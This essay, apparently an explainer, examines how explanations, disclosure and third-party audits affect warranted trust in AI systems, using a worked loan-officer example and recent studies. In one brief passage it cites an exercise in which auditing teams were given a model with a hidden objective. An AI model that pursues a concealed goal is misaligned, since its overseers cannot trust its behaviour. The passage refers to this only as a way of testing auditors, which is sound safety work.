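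Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust: the model's reasoning (intrinsic trust) and its behaviour (extrinsic trust). Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies or one whose diagnoses have usually been right.

An explanation supports intrinsic trust only if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output and the reader already has some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A layperson can follow a short decision tree for diagnosing tumours without knowing whether its questions are the right ones. She can rely on the tree's track record without medical knowledge, but only if she knows that someone has tested it on patients like her.

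### A system that is right 80 times in 100

Suppose loan officers get a recommendation to approve or refuse in each of 100 cases, and 80 of the recommendations are right. The lender then adds explanations, and the officers accept more of the recommendations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
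| All recommendations accepted | 62 | 84 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 80 |

When given explanations, the officers showed more trust in the recommendations, as measured by what they did, but became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, they were 40 percentage points more likely to accept a right recommendation than a wrong one, and this difference fell to 30 points with explanations.

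Even so, the officers make more correct decisions. There are only two options, so an officer decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Because most recommendations are right, accepting more of them helps. The lender could truthfully announce that explanations had increased both trust and accuracy, but officers who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would also have made 80 correct decisions.

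Whether the explanations help depends on how good the system is. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, the share of correct decisions is

*p* × (acceptance of right ones) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance of wrong ones)

The explanations raise the two acceptance rates by 0.2 and 0.3, so the share of correct decisions changes by

0.2*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.5*p* − 0.3

The explanations make no net difference to the number of correct decisions when the system is right in 60 of 100 cases (*p* = 0.6). If it were right in only 50, the same explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 70 to 65. That could happen for a group the system assesses poorly, such as seasonal workers, even while the lender's decisions become more accurate overall.

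The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. With the explanations, people reject 16 fewer right recommendations but accept six more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good.

A different explanation could help people decide which recommendations to accept. Jacovi and colleagues point out that learning which cases a model gets right can increase people's trust in its answers, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the lender's system is right for 48 of 50 employees but only 32 of 50 self-employed applicants. An officer who knows this can accept the recommendations for employees and judge the self-employed applicants herself. If she gets 38 of them right, 86 of the 100 decisions will be correct, compared with 80 for the system alone.

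### Reported trust

Three measurements are easy to confuse in studies of trust. Reported trust is what people say in a questionnaire, reliance is whether they act on a system's advice, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept advice despite having reservations about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). The explanations in the loan example reduced under-reliance and doubled over-reliance.

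*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a positive correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular system.

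Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. Even a much stronger correlation between explainability and trust would not have shown that people trusted the right systems. A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust, which would weaken the correlation and make explainability look less effective.

Other things may matter more to people's trust than transparency. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations of how the tool calculated their footprint, but they trusted it largely because they believed it was made by researchers, not a company seeking profit. The details of the calculation made no notable difference to their experience or to whether they intended to use the tool.

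Openness can also lower trust. In the 13 experiments reported in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which had more than 5,000 participants, people trusted others less when they disclosed using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect also appeared among people who knew AI well and used it often.

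These experiments measured trust in the professor, firm or designer, not in the AI. Disclosure lowered that trust, which is a problem for anyone who wants disclosure to raise it, but not necessarily for O'Neill, because a student may have good reason to trust a professor less for handing the grading to AI. The percentages don't show whether the loss of trust was warranted, but they do show why people might keep quiet about using AI, although University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that trust falls even further if someone else exposes them later. A general duty to disclose would at least stop people who hide their AI use from gaining an advantage over those who admit it.

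### Reliance and accuracy

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest real tests of the loan example. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 cars, with photographs, technical details and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model's recommendation was right 75% of the time.

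A quarter of the participants saw only the recommendation. The others also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, or a written explanation, or both:

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
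| With both | 77% | 65% | 67% |

People who saw more information made more correct decisions, mainly because they agreed with the model more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed, whereas it fell in the invented example. People who saw the least information were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, compared with 13 points for those who saw the most. All four groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

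The evidence that people followed right advice more often is fairly well established. The rise in following wrong advice between the least and most detailed displays is less certain, because each participant saw only four wrong recommendations and the difference could be due to chance. But when Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who didn't, they found that the verdicts made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice.

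When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them made participants more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants followed right advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, but caught only 25% of the wrong recommendations instead of 38%. The researchers had made the model equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

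Participants couldn't learn any of this during the study, because nobody told them whether their decisions were correct. In practice, conflicting verdicts may well indicate a problem, and people who get feedback might learn to use them. Participants also received a fixed £2.50 and lost nothing by choosing badly, so the experiment lacked one of the conditions in Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust.

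Higher stakes may not stop people from relying on bad AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when they could earn money for correct answers. When no money was offered, they were more confident and answered more questions than people without AI, but were right only about a third as often.

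Earlier studies mostly found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further. In another, covering 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Some changes do seem to help people catch errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one several years ago that still looks sensible. In their experiments, a model that predicted apartment prices made its large mistakes on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. When the researchers added a note saying that such an apartment was unusual, people who could see the model's formula were essentially no longer worse than others at correcting these mistakes. People who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing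 the model's.

Unlike the formula, the note directed attention to the apartment and gave people a reason to doubt the model in that case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who made more use of a system's explanations said they relied on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. The relationships were weak and don't show which came first. Some participants did use explanations critically, treating logical fallacies in them as a sign that the answer might be wrong.

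This suggests showing the loan officer the applicant's original payment records next to the recommendation and marking cases unlike those in the training data. A written justification generated by the software is probably less useful, even if officers say they like it.

### Trusting the auditor instead

Most people have no way to check a frontier model, and much of the relevant evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, and that the public needs auditors who can examine the secret evidence.

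Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "by proxy" because laypeople trust the model on the strength of their trust in an expert who has examined it. The question is then whether that expert, a person or an organisation, deserves their trust. Someone could audit the auditor, but then someone would have to audit that person too. In a lecture reproduced by the University of Cambridge, the speaker argues that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that at some point people have to trust.

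Still, it is usually easier to judge an auditor than a neural network. The most useful thing to know is how often the auditor passes systems that should fail. Suppose 100 lenders each claim that their software treats young applicants fairly, and 80 of the claims are true. A strict auditor passes 76 of the 80 fair systems and two of the 20 unfair ones. Of its 78 passes, 97% are fair. A lenient auditor passes all 80 fair systems and 18 of the unfair ones. Of its 98 passes, 82% are fair, hardly more than the 80% a reader could have assumed without any audit.

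Two auditors who check lenders for unfairness may both have excellent qualifications and issue identical certificates. A layperson can't calculate their error rates, because nobody knows for certain which real lenders are unfair. But a supervisor could give auditors test systems with known faults, much as Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and publish how many faults each auditor finds.

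Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want funding for independent studies of audit quality. The public can easily check whether an auditor is accredited, but accreditation is useful only if bad auditors lose it.

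Readers can also check who paid for the audit, whether the company could block publication, what the auditor was unable to see, and whether the auditor has ever published a conclusion that a client disliked. METR has publicly disagreed with some of Anthropic's claims, which gives readers more reason to believe METR when it agrees. A stated assurance level would also help if readers know what the levels mean.

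None of this can work if audits never reach the public, and many people in the survey of users, builders and policymakers didn't know whether any were available. O'Neill warns against separating the two purposes of accountability into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A confidential report can pressure a company to behave well, but the published summary has to give outsiders information they can judge.

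Sometimes a company can offer evidence that people can judge without an expert. The essay *A Point of View* gives the example of a shop that accepts returns without asking questions, which suggests that the shop is confident in what it sells. A lender could promise to have a person review any loan refusal within a week and to pay compensation if the software had used wrong data. This promise would soon become expensive if the lender's data were full of errors.

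### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, rejected the idea behind its guidelines the week they appeared. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)."

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, as Freiman (2022) explains in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*. Someone may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a shelf collapses. On this view, trust assumes goodwill or the ability to make a commitment, and software has neither. People who talk about trusting software may also start to hold it responsible. If a lender says that "the AI made a mistake", that statement leaves out the people who bought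 the system, tested it and set the cut-off score.

Metzinger also objected to trustworthy AI on political grounds, calling it a marketing story invented by industry. He argued that companies use ethical debate to delay regulation, a practice he called "ethics washing". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* describes how prolonging the debate delays binding laws. The group's membership gave his suspicion some support. AlgorithmWatch counted 24 business representatives among the 52 members, compared with 17 academics and five people from civil society.

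The EU later passed the AI Act, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it. Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. In 2020, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the conceptual problem remained but the emphasis on trustworthiness was "ethically laudable".

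Freiman reports several replies to the conceptual objection. Some philosophers treat trust in technology as shorthand for trust in the people behind it, as when someone crossing a bridge trusts its builders and maintenance crew. Others think the traditional definition is too narrow, because it also makes sense to speak of trusting a guide dog, a prosthetic leg or an institution. Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a trustworthy model as one that can keep to a stated contract, which requires no goodwill.

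For most practical purposes, the lender could replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" without losing anything. An auditor can test whether a network is reliable, and the applicant can still decide whether to believe the result. But Metzinger also argued that reliable AI makes an unethical company's unethical behaviour more effective, and this point applies whichever word the lender uses. A lender with an excellent network could use it to find the borrowers most likely to accept an unfair interest rate. The network would do well in an audit of its accuracy, and a borrower would learn what she needed to know only if someone examined how the lender used it.

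AlgorithmWatch raised a different problem with the draft. If trust means being willing to rely on someone without checking, transparency can't be central to it, because people who trust a system will rarely want to inspect it. AlgorithmWatch gave transparency only a complementary role. It also asked what happens to trust when a developer retrains a system, since the system people trusted may no longer exist.

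People can have good reason to trust a system they haven't checked themselves, as long as somebody checks it and they would hear about a bad result. Few airline passengers read accident reports, but most would notice if regulators grounded an aircraft. These conditions are harder to meet when a system is retrained, because the public can hear about a bad result for the new version only if someone has tested that version. Trust in a system that changes every month therefore has to rest partly on the organisation that changes it.

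### Seeing without the power to act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that being able to see a system is not the same as understanding or governing it. They list ten limitations of transparency. One of the most serious is that it can be disconnected from power. Exposure works only if the people exposed have something to fear from it. If an organisation carries on as before, disclosure may only make the public more cynical.

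They also object that transparency puts the work on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and act on it. This assumes they have alternatives. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit when they say loan applicants can trust a credit-scoring model if they have a choice about using it. If every lender in a town buys the same software, an applicant who reads its documentation and decides not to trust it can only act on her decision by going without a loan.

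The objection is strongest against disclosure that has no consequences. Suppose the lender publishes that its old formula wrongly refused 14% of good payers under 30 and 8% of older ones, and then changes nothing. Young applicants would have evidence that they are at a disadvantage, and might justifiably distrust the lender, but they would have no better chance of getting a loan.

But information can also give people power they would otherwise lack. CK could challenge Dun & Bradstreet's explanation partly because she had seen that the score it sent her made no sense. Applicants don't have to do everything alone, since a consumer group can compare hundreds of refusals and a journalist can publish the result. O'Neill adds that accountability can change behaviour before anyone complains, because managers know that a bad audit will have unwelcome consequences.

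The replies only partly answer Ananny and Crawford, because someone must have the power to impose those consequences. CK needed a legal right and several courts, and she still waited for years. If a regulator could suspend the lender's software over the gap between 14% and 8%, the lender would have a reason to close it, and an applicant under 30 would have a better reason to trust the next decision than the published figures alone give her.
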